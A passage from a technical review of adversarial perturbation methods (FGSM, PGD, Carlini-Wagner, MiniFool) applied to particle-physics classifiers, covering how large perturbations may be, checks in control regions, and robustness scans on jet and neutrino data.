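The allowed region is an ellipsoid, longest in the direction of the inputs with the largest spreads. The NGM step ends exactly on its surface, but usually not at the best point. To find the best point, substitute $u_i=\delta_i/s_i$. The limit becomes $\lVert u\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$ and the first-order rise in the loss becomes $\sum_is_ig_iu_i$, so $u_i$ should be proportional to $s_ig_i$. Converting back gives

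$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_i^2g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_js_j^2g_j^2}}.$$

The correct step weights each gradient component by the variance, while NGM weights it by the standard deviation. The MIT lecture slides *Unconstrained minimization* give the general rule for ellipsoids and show that the steepest step is an ordinary gradient step in rescaled coordinates.

Suppose two inputs have equal gradients of 1 and spreads of 1 and 0.1. NGM moves them by $0.71\varepsilon$ and $0.071\varepsilon$, which raises the loss by $0.78\varepsilon$. The correct step moves them by $0.995\varepsilon$ and $0.010\varepsilon$, which raises the loss by $1.005\varepsilon$, so NGM achieves 77% of the possible increase. NGM is still a usable attack because, to first order, it always raises the loss. The two steps are the same if all the spreads are equal.

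De Moor later dropped the spreads, which turned NGM into R-NGM and made the result depend more on the units of the inputs. If we multiply $x_1$ by ten in the three-input example, as if switching from centimetres to millimetres, and divide its weight by ten, the classifier's predictions stay the same but the weights become 0.2, 1 and 0.02. An R-NGM step of 0.1 then moves $x_1$ by 0.020, which is 0.002 in the old units. The strong input $x_1$ now moves no further than the nearly useless one, and the loss increase falls from 0.065 to 0.028.

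More generally, multiplying an input by $c$ divides its gradient by $c$, and converting the shift back to the old units divides it by $c$ again, so the input's movement relative to the others changes by a factor of $1/c^2$. For FGSM the factor is $1/c$. Only the correct ellipsoid step is unaffected, because the spread grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks.

Standardising the inputs before using R-NGM solves this problem. Every input then has a standard deviation of 1, and R-NGM gives the steepest step for shifts measured in standard deviations. Measuring shifts this way is still only a convention, since an input's spread across jets can be much larger or smaller than the simulator's likely error in it. The next section covers limits based on the errors themselves.

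### Input gradients and feature importance

De Moor's reason for dropping the spreads was that the gradient already indicates how important each input is. The argument starts from integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. It follows a straight line from a neutral reference point $x'$ to the event $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way. De Moor applies it to the loss instead of the score for one class:

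$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial L(\theta,\,x'+\alpha(x-x'),\,y)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

If the reference is an "empty" jet with all inputs at zero, and a single gradient at the jet itself stands in for the integral, this becomes

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx x_i\,g_i.$$

FGSM, NGM and R-NGM use the same gradient $g_i$ but replace the factor $x_i$. R-NGM shifts each input in proportion to $g_i$, so inputs with more influence on the loss move further. Sarkar likewise describes R-NGM as preserving the mapping of feature importance.

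In De Moor's nominally trained network, the mean gradient length was 0.059 for charged particles, 0.010 for neutral particles and 0.0013 for secondary vertices. An R-NGM attack on this network would therefore tend to move the charged-particle inputs most, which makes sense for a tagger that relies on displaced tracks.

But R-NGM is only a rough guide to importance. Changing an input's units changes $g_i$ but not the product $x_ig_i$, so R-NGM follows importance only if the inputs have comparable scales. The approximation also replaces an average over a whole path with the gradient at one point. An important input can have a small gradient there, for instance if its value is so extreme that a small change makes no difference. We therefore can't conclude from the low figure for secondary vertices that the network ignores them.

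### Several steps: projected gradient descent

The linear approximation holds only near the nominal jet. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that its predictions closely matched the average damage in their experiments. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the network was not linear along the path from an input to its FGSM version, and was even less linear in that direction than in random ones. An FGSM step can therefore overshoot and land where the loss is no higher than before, as Stein and colleagues note.

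Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start at the nominal jet or at a random point in the allowed region.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point $x^{t}$ and take a step of size $\alpha$.
3. If the new point is outside the allowed region, move it back to the nearest allowed point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $k$ steps are complete.

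For the FGSM box, the update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big[x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\big],$$

where the projection $\Pi$ clips each input to within $\varepsilon$ of its nominal value. Despite the name, PGD climbs the loss. FGSM is the special case with one step of size $\alpha=\varepsilon$ from the nominal jet.

PGD can still stop at a local maximum when there is a higher one elsewhere in the box. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters on images of digits and everyday objects. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. The loss also levelled off after a few steps. Mądry and colleagues concluded that other gradient-based searches were unlikely to do much better,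 although they could not exclude isolated higher maxima. Their evidence comes from images and may not carry over to jets.

PGD with $k$ steps requires $k$ passes per jet. De Moor's transformer took about a day to train normally, so FGSM would take about two days and PGD with six steps about a week, the longest run feasible for De Moor. Studies of image classifiers often use 20 to 40 steps.

Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2024) could run PGD in *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks* because their network was much smaller, with 602 inputs and 88,001 parameters. They used five steps of 0.01 with $\varepsilon=0.007$. Since each step is larger than $\varepsilon$, the first one ends at the FGSM point after clipping. The other four adjust the inputs whose gradients have changed sign.

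Flek and colleagues shrink the steps as an input moves away from its nominal value, multiplying each step by $\exp(-z_i^2/2)$, where $z_i$ is the input's current shift divided by its uncertainty. Steps are 61% of their initial size at a shift of one standard deviation and 14% at two. Bechtle and colleagues keep only the gradient's sign, as FGSM does, but they use it to list candidate shifts and then choose among them with a second criterion.

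### The smallest change that flips the prediction

FGSM, R-NGM and PGD all limit the size of the change and try to maximise the loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a wrong class. In its most common form, it minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

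Here $t$ is the wrong class the attack targets, and the $Z_i$ are the logits, the network's class scores before it converts them to probabilities. The function $f$ falls as the target's logit rises relative to the others, and stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident mistake. The constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed.

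The three-input example shows the effect of $c$. With two classes and $\kappa=0$, the attack on the bottom jet minimises $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\max(z,0)$. As long as $z$ stays positive, the minimum is at $\delta=-\tfrac{c}{2}(2,\,1,\,0.02)$. With $c=0.2$, the shift is $(-0.2,\,-0.1,\,-0.002)$, which lowers $z$ to 0.5, and the jet is still classified as "bottom". With $c=0.4$, the shift is $(-0.4,\,-0.2,\,-0.004)$ and $z$ reaches 0, the boundary between the classes. Increasing $c$ further does not change the shift. The jet is therefore 0.447 from the boundary, in the same direction as the R-NGM step.

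For a deep network there is no such formula, and if $c$ is too large, the search moves too quickly towards the boundary and misses shorter routes. The paper therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. It tries 20 values with up to 10,000 optimisation steps each, or up to 200,000 passes per image. In most cases, 1,000 steps per value would have been nearly enough.

The paper also explains why logits work better than cross-entropy in this search. When a network is confident, its output probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the input. The gradient of the cross-entropy is therefore tiny at first and grows enormously near the boundary, so no single $c$ suits both stages. Logits change much more evenly. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen target classes, using logits made the average successful perturbation about 20% shorter than using cross-entropy.

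Flek and colleagues adapted this attack to particle physics by measuring each shift in units of the input's uncertainty and adding penalties that keep the perturbed sample realistic. They note that PGD tends to push inputs to the edge of the allowed region because, in its basic form, it has no penalty for larger changes. The Carlini-Wagner objective includes such a penalty, so it also estimates how large an error, in standard deviations, would be enough to change a jet's predicted class. The attack needs too many passes to be practical for training a large tagger, but it can be used on a sample of jets after training.

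## Limiting the change to each measured value

The size of the change an attack may make to an input should depend on what the input measures and how wrong the simulator could be about it. The rules below apply to one event at a time and determine which values an attack may change and by how much.

### Values that should stay fixed

Some of a tagger's inputs are counts, such as the number of tracks in a jet, and an FGSM step might change 7 tracks to an impossible 7.02. *Investigation of robustness of b-Tagging algorithms for the CMS Experiment* (Stein, 2021) therefore left the five integer inputs of a 67-input tagger unchanged. Rounding the counts to whole numbers would not be enough, because other inputs depend on them. For example, an attack that removed a track would also have to blank out every input describing that track.

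Default values need the same treatment. If a jet has only two tracks, the software fills the inputs reserved for a third with a fixed number. In Stein's sample, about two thirds of the jets had some default values, mostly because they lacked a secondary vertex or enough tracks. A default cannot be slightly wrong, since the track either exists or does not. Stein notes that turning valid values into defaults would be more natural, but this would imitate a broken sensor or a failed reconstruction rather than an error in the theory.

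Other values stay fixed for similar reasons. Flek and colleagues do not change a track's electric charge in their 2026 paper on hidden systematics. Nachman and Shimmin do not let an attack add particles to a jet. Data from IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, can be arranged as images. *MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025) changes only the pixels that recorded a signal.

Perturbed values must also remain physically possible. Momenta and light signals cannot be negative, and a jet should not leave the region the analysis selects. When Stein applied FGSM with an attack size of 0.02, the attack moved some jets at the edge of the tracker's acceptance outside it. Clipping each value to its physical range after every step prevents this.

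These exclusions leave out some realistic errors. The parton shower can easily produce the wrong number of tracks, and the mock data in the ICARUS test described earlier differed from the simulation by added sensor noise. An attack that keeps counts fixed and adds no signal to silent sensors cannot reproduce either error. Stein therefore warns that such an attack gives no upper bound on how much mismodelling could reduce the tagger's performance. Training on simulations with different shower settings or noise levels is a better way to cover these errors.

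### Capping the change at a fraction of the value

In *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, Stein and colleagues limit each shift to 25% of the input's original value. In the input's own units, the capped FGSM step is

$$\delta_i=\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\min\big(\varepsilon s_i,\;0.25\,|x_i|\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the input's standard deviation. Suppose a track misses the collision point by 0.05 mm, the spread of this input is 0.4 mm and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. FGSM alone would move the value by $0.05\times0.4=0.02$ mm, or 40% of the original value. The cap allows only $0.25\times0.05=0.0125$ mm. It takes effect for all displacements below 0.08 mm:

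| Displacement | FGSM step | Cap | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.02 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| 0.01 mm | 0.02 mm | 0.0025 mm | 0.0025 mm |
| 0.05 mm | 0.02 mm | 0.0125 mm | 0.0125 mm |
| 0.08 mm | 0.02 mm | 0.02 mm | 0.02 mm |
| 0.20 mm | 0.02 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.02 mm |

The cap is meant to exclude distortions that would be easy to detect. It also prevents a value from changing sign. This matters for displacements, because tracks from bottom hadrons tend to have positive values, while those in light jets are spread almost evenly around zero. But a misaligned sensor would shift small and large displacements by the same distance, and could easily push a small one across zero. The cap is therefore least realistic for small displacements, which are the most common in light jets.

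Even with the cap, an attack with $\varepsilon=0.05$ lowered the tagger's AUC for bottom against light jets from 0.946 to 0.883, although the input histograms Stein and colleagues checked stayed within the usual 10–20% agreement between simulation and data. They used the cap only for testing, and trained with a smaller $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and no cap. At this smaller size, the cap in the example above would apply only below 0.016 mm.

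Stein (2022), in *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS*, describes a similar setup for DeepJet, a CMS tagger with 613 inputs. Perturbed test inputs could change by at most 20%. FGSM reduced DeepJet's performance more than the smaller tagger's, which Stein attributes to DeepJet's several hundred additional inputs. A cap on each value doesn't limit how many values shift together.

### Limits based on measurement uncertainty

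A single $\varepsilon$ for all standardised inputs can distort some of them far more than others. In Stein's thesis, an FGSM attack with $\varepsilon=0.02$ barely changed the distribution of jet directions but produced four peaks in the distribution of the significance of a track's three-dimensional displacement. Values far outside the range of most jets inflate this input's standard deviation, so a shift of 0.02 standard deviations is still large for a typical jet.

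Nachman and Shimmin instead set a different limit for each type of measurement. In each step, their FGSM attack changed a particle's transverse momentum by 0.1% and each of its two angles by a fixed 0.001. Ten steps could change the momentum by about 1% and each angle by 0.01.

In their 2026 paper, Flek and colleagues assign each input an uncertainty proportional to its value,

$$\sigma_i=f_i\,|x_i|,$$

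and let it move by at most $3\sigma_i$. The fractions $f_i$ for their quark-gluon tagger are meant to reflect detector resolution:

| Track input | Uncertainty | Largest allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| Transverse momentum | 2% | 6% |
| Angles relative to the jet axis | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Displacement from the collision point | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Electric charge | none | none |

A proportional uncertainty is reasonable for momentum but not for displacement. A track displaced by 0.05 mm could move by at most 0.00075 mm, which is far too little for a silicon tracker to resolve, and a track with zero displacement could not move at all. For a variant of their attack based on the Carlini-Wagner objective, Flek and colleagues therefore replace $|x_i|$ by 1 whenever it is smaller than 1. Every displacement then has an uncertainty of at least 0.005 mm if the input is in millimetres but 0.05 mm if it is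 in centimetres, although the physical limit should not depend on the choice of units.

Limits proportional to the measured value also cause a problem for the azimuthal angle, which is measured around the beam from an arbitrary starting direction. With an uncertainty of 0.1%, a jet at 0.1 radians would have an uncertainty of 0.0001 radians, and a jet at 3 radians would have one of 0.003. Rotating the coordinate system could swap these uncertainties without any change to the detector. Flek and colleagues used a proportional limit for the azimuthal angles in their classifier for top-quark events. A fixed limit in radians, like Nachman and Shimmin's, avoids the problem.

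A similar problem affects momentum components. In a third test, Flek and colleagues gave a track's momentum an uncertainty of 4% along one axis perpendicular to the beam ($p_x$) and 0.1% along the other ($p_y$), to avoid artificially disturbing the balance of momentum in the event. The momentum of a 50 GeV muon could therefore change by up to 6 GeV if the muon flew along the first axis, but by only 0.15 GeV if it flew along the second. Perturbing the track's transverse momentum and angle, then computing both components from them, would be more consistent.

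A simple model that works for most inputs has a fixed part and a proportional part:

$$\sigma_i^2=a_i^2+(f_ix_i)^2.$$

The constant $a_i$ is the uncertainty at zero, in the input's own units. For an angle, $f_i$ is zero.

The limit should be based on the error in the simulated detector resolution, plus any shift in the average, rather than on the full resolution. The resolution describes how much repeated measurements of the same particle would scatter, and the simulation already includes this scatter. If the simulation scatters momenta by 2.0% and the real detector by 2.2%, matching them would take an additional random shift of only $\sqrt{2.2^2-2.0^2}\approx0.9\%$, so a limit based on the full resolution would be more than twice as wide as needed. Errors in the shower or hadronisation change the true momenta of the particles, and detector uncertainties place no limit on these changes. The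 differences between simulators are a better guide to their size.

### MiniFool: weighing the change against the uncertainty

MiniFool has no hard limit on the shifts. It makes them increasingly costly as they grow relative to the uncertainty. For an event $x$ with $N$ inputs, it looks for the shifts $\delta_i$ that minimise

$$\lambda=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}+\beta\,\big(p_c(x+\delta)-g\big)^2.$$

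The first term is the average squared shift in units of the uncertainty. In the second, $p_c$ is the classifier's probability for $c$, the class it originally predicted, and $g$ is the target for that probability, usually 0. The factor $\beta$ balances the two terms and is 1 by default. If a few shifts that add little to the first term are enough to lower the probability, MiniFool makes them. Otherwise the minimum is close to the original event and the prediction stays the same.

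The formula implies a limit on the total change. At the original event, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1 (with $\beta=1$ and $g=0$). The minimum cannot be higher than this, so the average squared shift is at most 1. Random errors of size $\sigma_i$ would also give an average squared shift of about 1. MiniFool's perturbations are therefore no larger overall than plausible random errors, but they all push the classifier's output in the same direction. With 784 inputs, the bound would still allow one of them to shift by up to $\sqrt{784}=28$ standard deviations if the others did not change.

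For inputs with correlated uncertainties, Flek and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of squares with

$$\delta^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Take two inputs with uncertainties of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. Raising both by 1 costs $2/(1+0.9)=1.05$, while raising one and lowering the other costs $2/(1-0.9)=20$. Without the covariance, both changes would cost 2. The attack then favours errors that would plausibly occur together.

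MiniFool measures how robust a prediction is by multiplying all the nominal uncertainties by a common factor $s$ and repeating the attack for many values of $s$. A prediction is robust if it flips only at $s\gg1$ and fragile if it flips at $s\le1$, since errors within the nominal uncertainties can then change it.

If each input to the three-input classifier from the previous section has a nominal uncertainty of 1, the example jet with $z=1$ changes class at $s\approx0.73$. A more confidently classified jet with $z=3$ changes class at $s\approx1.26$.

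The scan can overestimate robustness when the classifier is almost certain. For a jet with $z=10$ and $s=5$, a shift of length 5 would lower the total cost from 1.0 to 0.39. But the probability hardly changes near the original event, so a search in small steps stops at a local minimum after a shift of about 0.008. Flek and colleagues checked that smaller steps gave identical results, but smaller steps would stop at the same minimum. Starting some searches from random points would be a better check.

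### Tests on digits, neutrinos and bottom jets

Flek and colleagues first tried MiniFool on handwritten digits. The network took $28\times28$ pixels as input and had an accuracy above 98%. They set each pixel's nominal uncertainty to its full brightness and used $s=0.2$. The attack changed the network's label for one correctly classified 9 to a 4, with 93% confidence. It changed the label for another 9 from an 8, with almost 99% confidence, to a 9, with 83% confidence. About 80% of the initially misclassified images received the correct label after the attack.

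They then scanned $s$ for about 200 correctly classified and 200 misclassified images. The network's confidence in its original answer fell much faster for the misclassified ones.

The second test concerned IceCube, which has 5,160 light sensors in about a cubic kilometre of ice. In 2024 the experiment reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, with an expected background of 0.5 events. One of the networks used in that search distinguishes tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos, which are the most critical background. Its input is three images of 60 by 500 pixels, one for each of the three sensor strings closest to the interaction. Each row represents a sensor and each column a 3.3-nanosecond interval. Flek and colleagues gave every pixel with a signal an uncertainty of 10%, roughly the experimental value.

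In one simulated example, the network had misclassified an electron neutrino as a tau neutrino with a score of 0.99. MiniFool lowered the score to 0.14. The largest change to any pixel was 2.2 standard deviations, and a combined test of all the changes gave a p-value of 1, so the changes were small enough to be random. However, this test measures only the size of the changes and cannot detect that they were coordinated to fool the network.

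Of the seven real candidates, one flipped at $s<1$. The other six flipped only at $s\approx10$, equivalent to uncertainties of about 100%, which the experiment can exclude. In simulation, electron neutrinos that the network had misclassified typically flipped at $s\lesssim1$, and correctly identified tau neutrinos at much larger values. The candidate that flipped at $s<1$ therefore behaves like a typical misclassified electron neutrino, but this does not prove that it is one. One such event is consistent with the expected background of 0.5 events.

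The third test used simulated top-quark events from CMS open data. Flek and colleagues trained DeepJet on 8 million jets, with another 2 million for validation, and attacked a separate sample of 1 million. Uncertainties for its more than 600 inputs are hard to determine, so they used the same value for all the normalised inputs:

| Factor $s$ | AUC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.932 |
| 0.0002 | Almost nominal |
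| 0.0003 | 0.887 |
| 1 | 0.752 |

The values of $s$ have no physical meaning here because the uncertainties are not realistic, and Flek and colleagues call the test a simple stress test. They were also limited to ten iterations per jet, so a fully converged attack might give different results.

They took a closer look at 200 jets that DeepJet had classified as bottom with at least 87% confidence, half of them correctly, running up to 1,000 iterations for each value of $s$. Again, the wrong classifications flipped more easily than the right ones. This comparison is more informative than the one with digits because the two groups had similar confidence, so the scan seems to add information beyond the confidence score. However, the samples were small, and the finding is about averages, so it can't reliably show whether a single jet was classified correctly.

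The scan needs no labels, so it can be applied to real data, as in the IceCube test. Using MiniFool for training would be harder because it can take up to a few seconds per event. Even at one second per jet, perturbing DeepJet's 8 million training jets once would take about 93 days on a single workstation. The objective would also have to change, because adversarial training needs perturbations that push the classifier away from the true class. MiniFool pushes it away from the predicted class, which often corrects the prediction when it was wrong.

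### Inputs computed from other inputs

Many taggers use both tracks and quantities computed from them. If an attack changes each input separately, the two can become inconsistent. Suppose a jet has tracks with displacement significances of 4, 3 and 2, and the tagger also takes their sum, 9. An attack lowers each track's value by 0.3 and the sum by 0.5. The track values now add up to 8.1 but the jet-level input is 8.5, which is impossible for any jet, however wrong the simulator was.

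Stein and colleagues accept this inconsistency and note that their attack does not fully account for correlations. Training on such jets could make a classifier robust to contradictory inputs that never occur in real data.

Nachman and Shimmin solved the problem by moving the calculation into the network. One of their classifiers uses four jet quantities, including the mass and momentum, to recognise jets from Z bosons. Its first layer computes these quantities from up to 64 particles with fixed formulas and has nothing to train. The attack changes only the particles, so the jet quantities always match. If $u$ stands for the particles and $h(u)$ for the derived quantities, the chain rule gives the gradient

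$$\frac{dL}{du}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}+\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial u}\right)^T\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

The first term is zero for this classifier because it uses the particles only through $h$. The second classifier takes the particles directly. Its fixed first layer centres each jet on its axis, so moving the whole jet does not help the attack.

Even with the inputs kept consistent, when Nachman and Shimmin applied FGSM to the signal jets, the gain in a search's sensitivity from using the classifier fell by about 30% for both networks. For the network with four jet quantities, the best threshold also moved, so a threshold chosen on nominal simulation would have made the search less sensitive than using no classifier.

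This solution requires a formula with a usable gradient. Finding secondary vertices and selecting tracks involve yes-or-no decisions, so a small shift can make a vertex appear or disappear. Stein could not recompute such quantities in the thesis because the dataset lacked the measurements they are computed from. Where these measurements are available, we can perturb the tracks, run the reconstruction again and use its output. We can also use a tagger that relies mostly on tracks. GN2 comes close, but it also takes the jet's momentum as an input, which should change when the momenta of the jet's tracks do.

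### Every event can still shift the same way

A change that is plausible for one jet may be implausible for a whole sample. Suppose an attack may change each jet's momentum by up to 2%, and it raises all of them by 2%. In a control region with 10,000 jets whose momenta have a standard deviation of 50% of the mean, the standard error of the average momentum is $50\%/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.5\%$, so the shift would be detectable at four standard errors.

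Flek and colleagues (2026) criticise MiniFool for this, arguing that realistic errors should scatter evenly around zero. They add penalties for one-sided shifts and for visible changes to the histograms. Their argument holds for random measurement errors, but a miscalibrated calorimeter shifts many jets the same way. A fixed rule against shared shifts would exclude this kind of mismodelling, so it is better to limit the shared shift to the calibration uncertainty.

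The attack can also shift different flavours in opposite directions, because it uses the labels. In a test by Stein and colleagues with a deliberately large $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, FGSM mostly moved the displacements in light jets towards positive values and those in bottom jets towards negative ones, which is opposite to the real difference between them. A misaligned sensor would not cause shifts that depend on flavour in this way, but an error in hadronisation could, since bottom and light jets contain different hadrons.

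### Checklist for a new input

1. **Decide whether the input may change.** Keep counts, categories, charges and default values fixed. Use alternative simulations to cover errors in them.
2. **Check whether it depends on other inputs.** If it does, recompute it after each perturbation instead of changing it directly.
3. **Find evidence for the size of the error.** For detector effects, use the uncertainty of the calibration or alignment, not the full resolution or the spread across jets. For shower and hadronisation effects, compare several simulators.
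4. **Choose a fixed limit, a proportional one or both.** A momentum usually needs a proportional part, a displacement needs a fixed part and an angle needs only a fixed part.
5. **Calculate the limit for three values.** Try zero, a typical value and an extreme one, and convert the allowed shifts to physical units. A displacement limit of 0.0001 mm or 10 mm is a sign that something is wrong.
6. **Change the units and rotate the event.** The limit should still allow the same physical shift.
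7. **Set the physical range.** Clip values that would become negative or leave the selected region, and let azimuthal angles wrap around.
8. **Separate shared from individual errors.** Set one limit for a shift common to all events and another for shifts that vary from event to event. Decide whether either may depend on flavour.
9. **Inspect some perturbed events.** Look at the largest shifts in a few hundred jets and, if possible, run the reconstruction again to confirm that a detector could have recorded them.

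## Keeping the perturbation hidden from control-region checks

Even with limits on each measured value, an attack can shift the histograms that physicists check in control regions. In 2019, Nachman and Shimmin built an attack that leaves those histograms almost unchanged, and measured how much sensitivity a search could lose without anyone noticing.

Such a loss is possible because physicists usually don't look at the signal region, where they expect most of the signal, until they have settled the whole analysis. Until then, they have to rely on the simulation to extrapolate from the control regions.

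### The search and its two classifiers

The signal in this study was Z bosons that decay to two quarks. If the Z boson is fast enough, both quarks end up in a single wide jet with two cores. The background was ordinary jets from quarks and gluons. Nachman and Shimmin simulated both in an ATLAS-like detector and kept jets with a transverse momentum above 300 GeV and a mass above 50 GeV.

They trained the two classifiers from the previous section on these jets. The particle-level network takes the transverse momentum and two angles of up to 64 particles, or 192 numbers. It processes each particle separately, adds up the results and classifies the sum. The summary network takes four quantities computed from the same particles: the jet's momentum, its angle to the beam, its mass and $D_2$, which indicates whether the jet has two cores. The AUC was 0.88 for the particle-level network and 0.79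 for the summary network.

The aim of a search is a high significance, which is roughly $S/\sqrt B$ for $S$ signal events on top of a much larger number $B$ of background events. A threshold that keeps a fraction $\epsilon_S$ of the signal and $\epsilon_B$ of the background multiplies the significance by

$$\frac{\epsilon_S}{\sqrt{\epsilon_B}}.$$

For example, keeping half the signal and 4% of the background gives a factor of $0.5/\sqrt{0.04}=2.5$. At their best thresholds, the particle-level network reached a factor of about 2.5 and the summary network about 1.5.

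### One mapping for all jets

To attack each classifier, Nachman and Shimmin trained a second network, $g$, that takes a jet's particles and returns a perturbed jet. For each particle it produces three numbers $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ between −1 and 1, which change the momentum $p_T$ and the angles $\eta$ and $\phi$:

$$p_T\to p_T(1+0.02\,t_1),\qquad \eta\to\eta+0.02\,t_2,\qquad \phi\to\phi+0.02\,t_3.$$

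The momentum can therefore change by at most 2% and each angle by at most 0.02. Together, these shifts can change the jet's mass considerably. For example, if a Z boson with a transverse momentum of 300 GeV decays into two quarks that share this momentum equally, the jet's two cores are about 0.61 apart. Moving every particle 0.02 towards the other core lowers the mass by about 7%, from 91 to 85 GeV.

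The perturbing network has a different loss for each class. Let $f(J)$ be the classifier's signal probability for a jet $J$. For a signal jet, the loss should be small if the classifier mistakes the perturbed jet for background. The classifier gives the background label a probability of $1-f$, so the cross-entropy for that label is

$$L_{\mathrm{sig}}=-\log\big(1-f(g(J))\big).$$

The published formula lacks the minus sign, although the paper describes training as minimising this loss. Without the minus sign, a signal jet would have a loss of −2.3 at a score of 0.9 and −0.1 at a score of 0.1, so training would push signal jets towards higher scores. With it, the losses are 2.3 and 0.1, so training pushes the scores down, as intended. Nachman and Shimmin showed the same formula in a January 2020 talk but spoke of maximising it, which is equivalent to minimising the corrected version. Their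 FGSM formula also has a sign error, because it adds the gradient of the loss for the background label, and moving a jet towards background requires subtracting it. In the results, both attacks move signal jets towards background, so the errors are probably only in the notation.

For a background jet, the loss penalises any visible change:

$$L_{\mathrm{bg}}=\lambda_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(J)-f(g(J))\big)^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\big(O_i(J)-O_i(g(J))\big)^2.$$

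The first term keeps the classifier's score the same. The $O_i$ are the jet's mass and momentum, which Nachman and Shimmin chose to preserve. The factors $\lambda$ set the size of the penalty for each change.

During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed and only those of $g$ change. The labels determine which loss applies, but $g$ itself takes only the particles. Suppose a fraction $\pi(J)$ of the training jets that look like $J$ are signal. The best perturbation for all of these jets then minimises

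$$\pi(J)\,L_{\mathrm{sig}}+\big(1-\pi(J)\big)\,L_{\mathrm{bg}}.$$

The mapping can push the jet towards background with little penalty when $\pi(J)$ is close to 1, but does best to leave it almost unchanged when $\pi(J)$ is close to 0. The perturbing network therefore also has to work as a classifier, and the attack can stay hidden only to the extent that signal and background jets look different.

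### A loss that the control region does not reveal

Nachman and Shimmin trained $g$ until it converged or the background distributions changed too much. They measured the change with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Their limits were 0.04 for the jet's mass and momentum and 0.02 for the classifier's score. A gap of 0.04 could mean that 54% of perturbed jets lie below some mass, compared with 50% of unperturbed jets.

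They chose these limits by judgement and note that a real analysis would base them on the amount of data and the known uncertainties. The limits are fairly loose for a large sample. With $n$ real jets and much more simulation, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level detects gaps above about $1.36/\sqrt n$. About 1,200 jets would therefore be enough to detect a gap of 0.04, and about 4,600 would be enough for a gap of 0.02.

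They also imitated the check that an experiment would make. They drew mock data from the perturbed background and compared them with the unperturbed background in a control region, defined as the low classifier scores where they expected a signal efficiency below 10%. For the particle-level network, the agreement was good in all three histograms:

| Histogram in the control region | $\chi^2$ / degrees of freedom | p-value |
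|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | 14.7 / 14 | 0.40 |
| Jet momentum | 25.0 / 40 | 0.97 |
| Jet mass | 37.8 / 40 | 0.57 |

An analyst would have no reason to suspect the simulation. In the signal jets, however, the same mapping noticeably distorted both the mass and the score, and the search lost much of its sensitivity:

| Classifier | Best significance factor, nominal | Loss under FGSM | Loss under the learned mapping |
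|---|---|---|---|
| Particle-level network | About 2.5 | About 30% | About 25% |
| Summary network | About 1.5 | About 30% | About 15% |

The figure for the summary network is uncertain, since Nachman and Shimmin gave about 8% in their talk. They attribute this network's smaller loss to its reliance on the jet's mass, which $g$ has to preserve in background jets. Even after these losses, the particle-level network would still be the better choice, with a factor of about 1.9 compared with 1.3.

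A loss of 25% would reduce an expected significance of 5 standard deviations to 3.75. Because the background hardly changes, nearly all of the loss comes from lower signal efficiency. A search that found nothing would therefore set a limit on the signal rate that was about 25% too strict, and might exclude a correct theory.

In flavour tagging, a scale factor of about 0.75 would reveal such an error. A search for a hypothetical particle has no such check.

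### Why a shared mapping is more like a simulator error

Nachman and Shimmin call their FGSM attack "too synthetic" because it changes only signal jets and does not protect any quantity that physicists could check. It also perturbs each signal jet separately. The learned mapping may shift values twice as far as the FGSM attack, yet it did less damage to both networks, so the added requirements on the mapping do restrict it.

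The talk compares the mapping $g$ to the difference between two detectors. The simulated and real detectors turn the same jet particles into slightly different measurements, and $g$ maps the simulated measurements to the real ones. It applies to both signal and background, since a detector responds to the particles that hit it, whichever process produced them.

Corrections used in real experiments have the same form. *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) lists several reasons why simulated electron and photon showers look different from real ones, including electronic noise, the material in front of the calorimeter and radiation damage. CMS trained a normalising flow, a network that learns an invertible transformation, to map simulated showers to real ones. The flow was trained on electrons from Z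 bosons, but CMS has already used the result in a study of Higgs bosons decaying to two photons, which makes sense only if electrons and photons share most of the error.

A shared mapping is still not automatically realistic. The perturbing network has four hidden layers of 300 units, enough to treat similar jets quite differently, and it was trained using the exact classifier under attack, which is not how simulator errors arise. But an error can affect signal more than background for physical reasons. If a simulation handled overlapping showers badly, it would get jets with two close cores wrong more often than jets with one, and the control region would contain few of them. A mapping that mostly changed jets with two close cores would therefore be plausible, while one that changed jets only because they were near the classifier's threshold would not.

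### What the study leaves out

The perturbing network cannot split a particle in two or add a new one. Nachman and Shimmin point out that these processes, which include small-angle splittings and the emission of low-energy particles, are hard to model in simulations.

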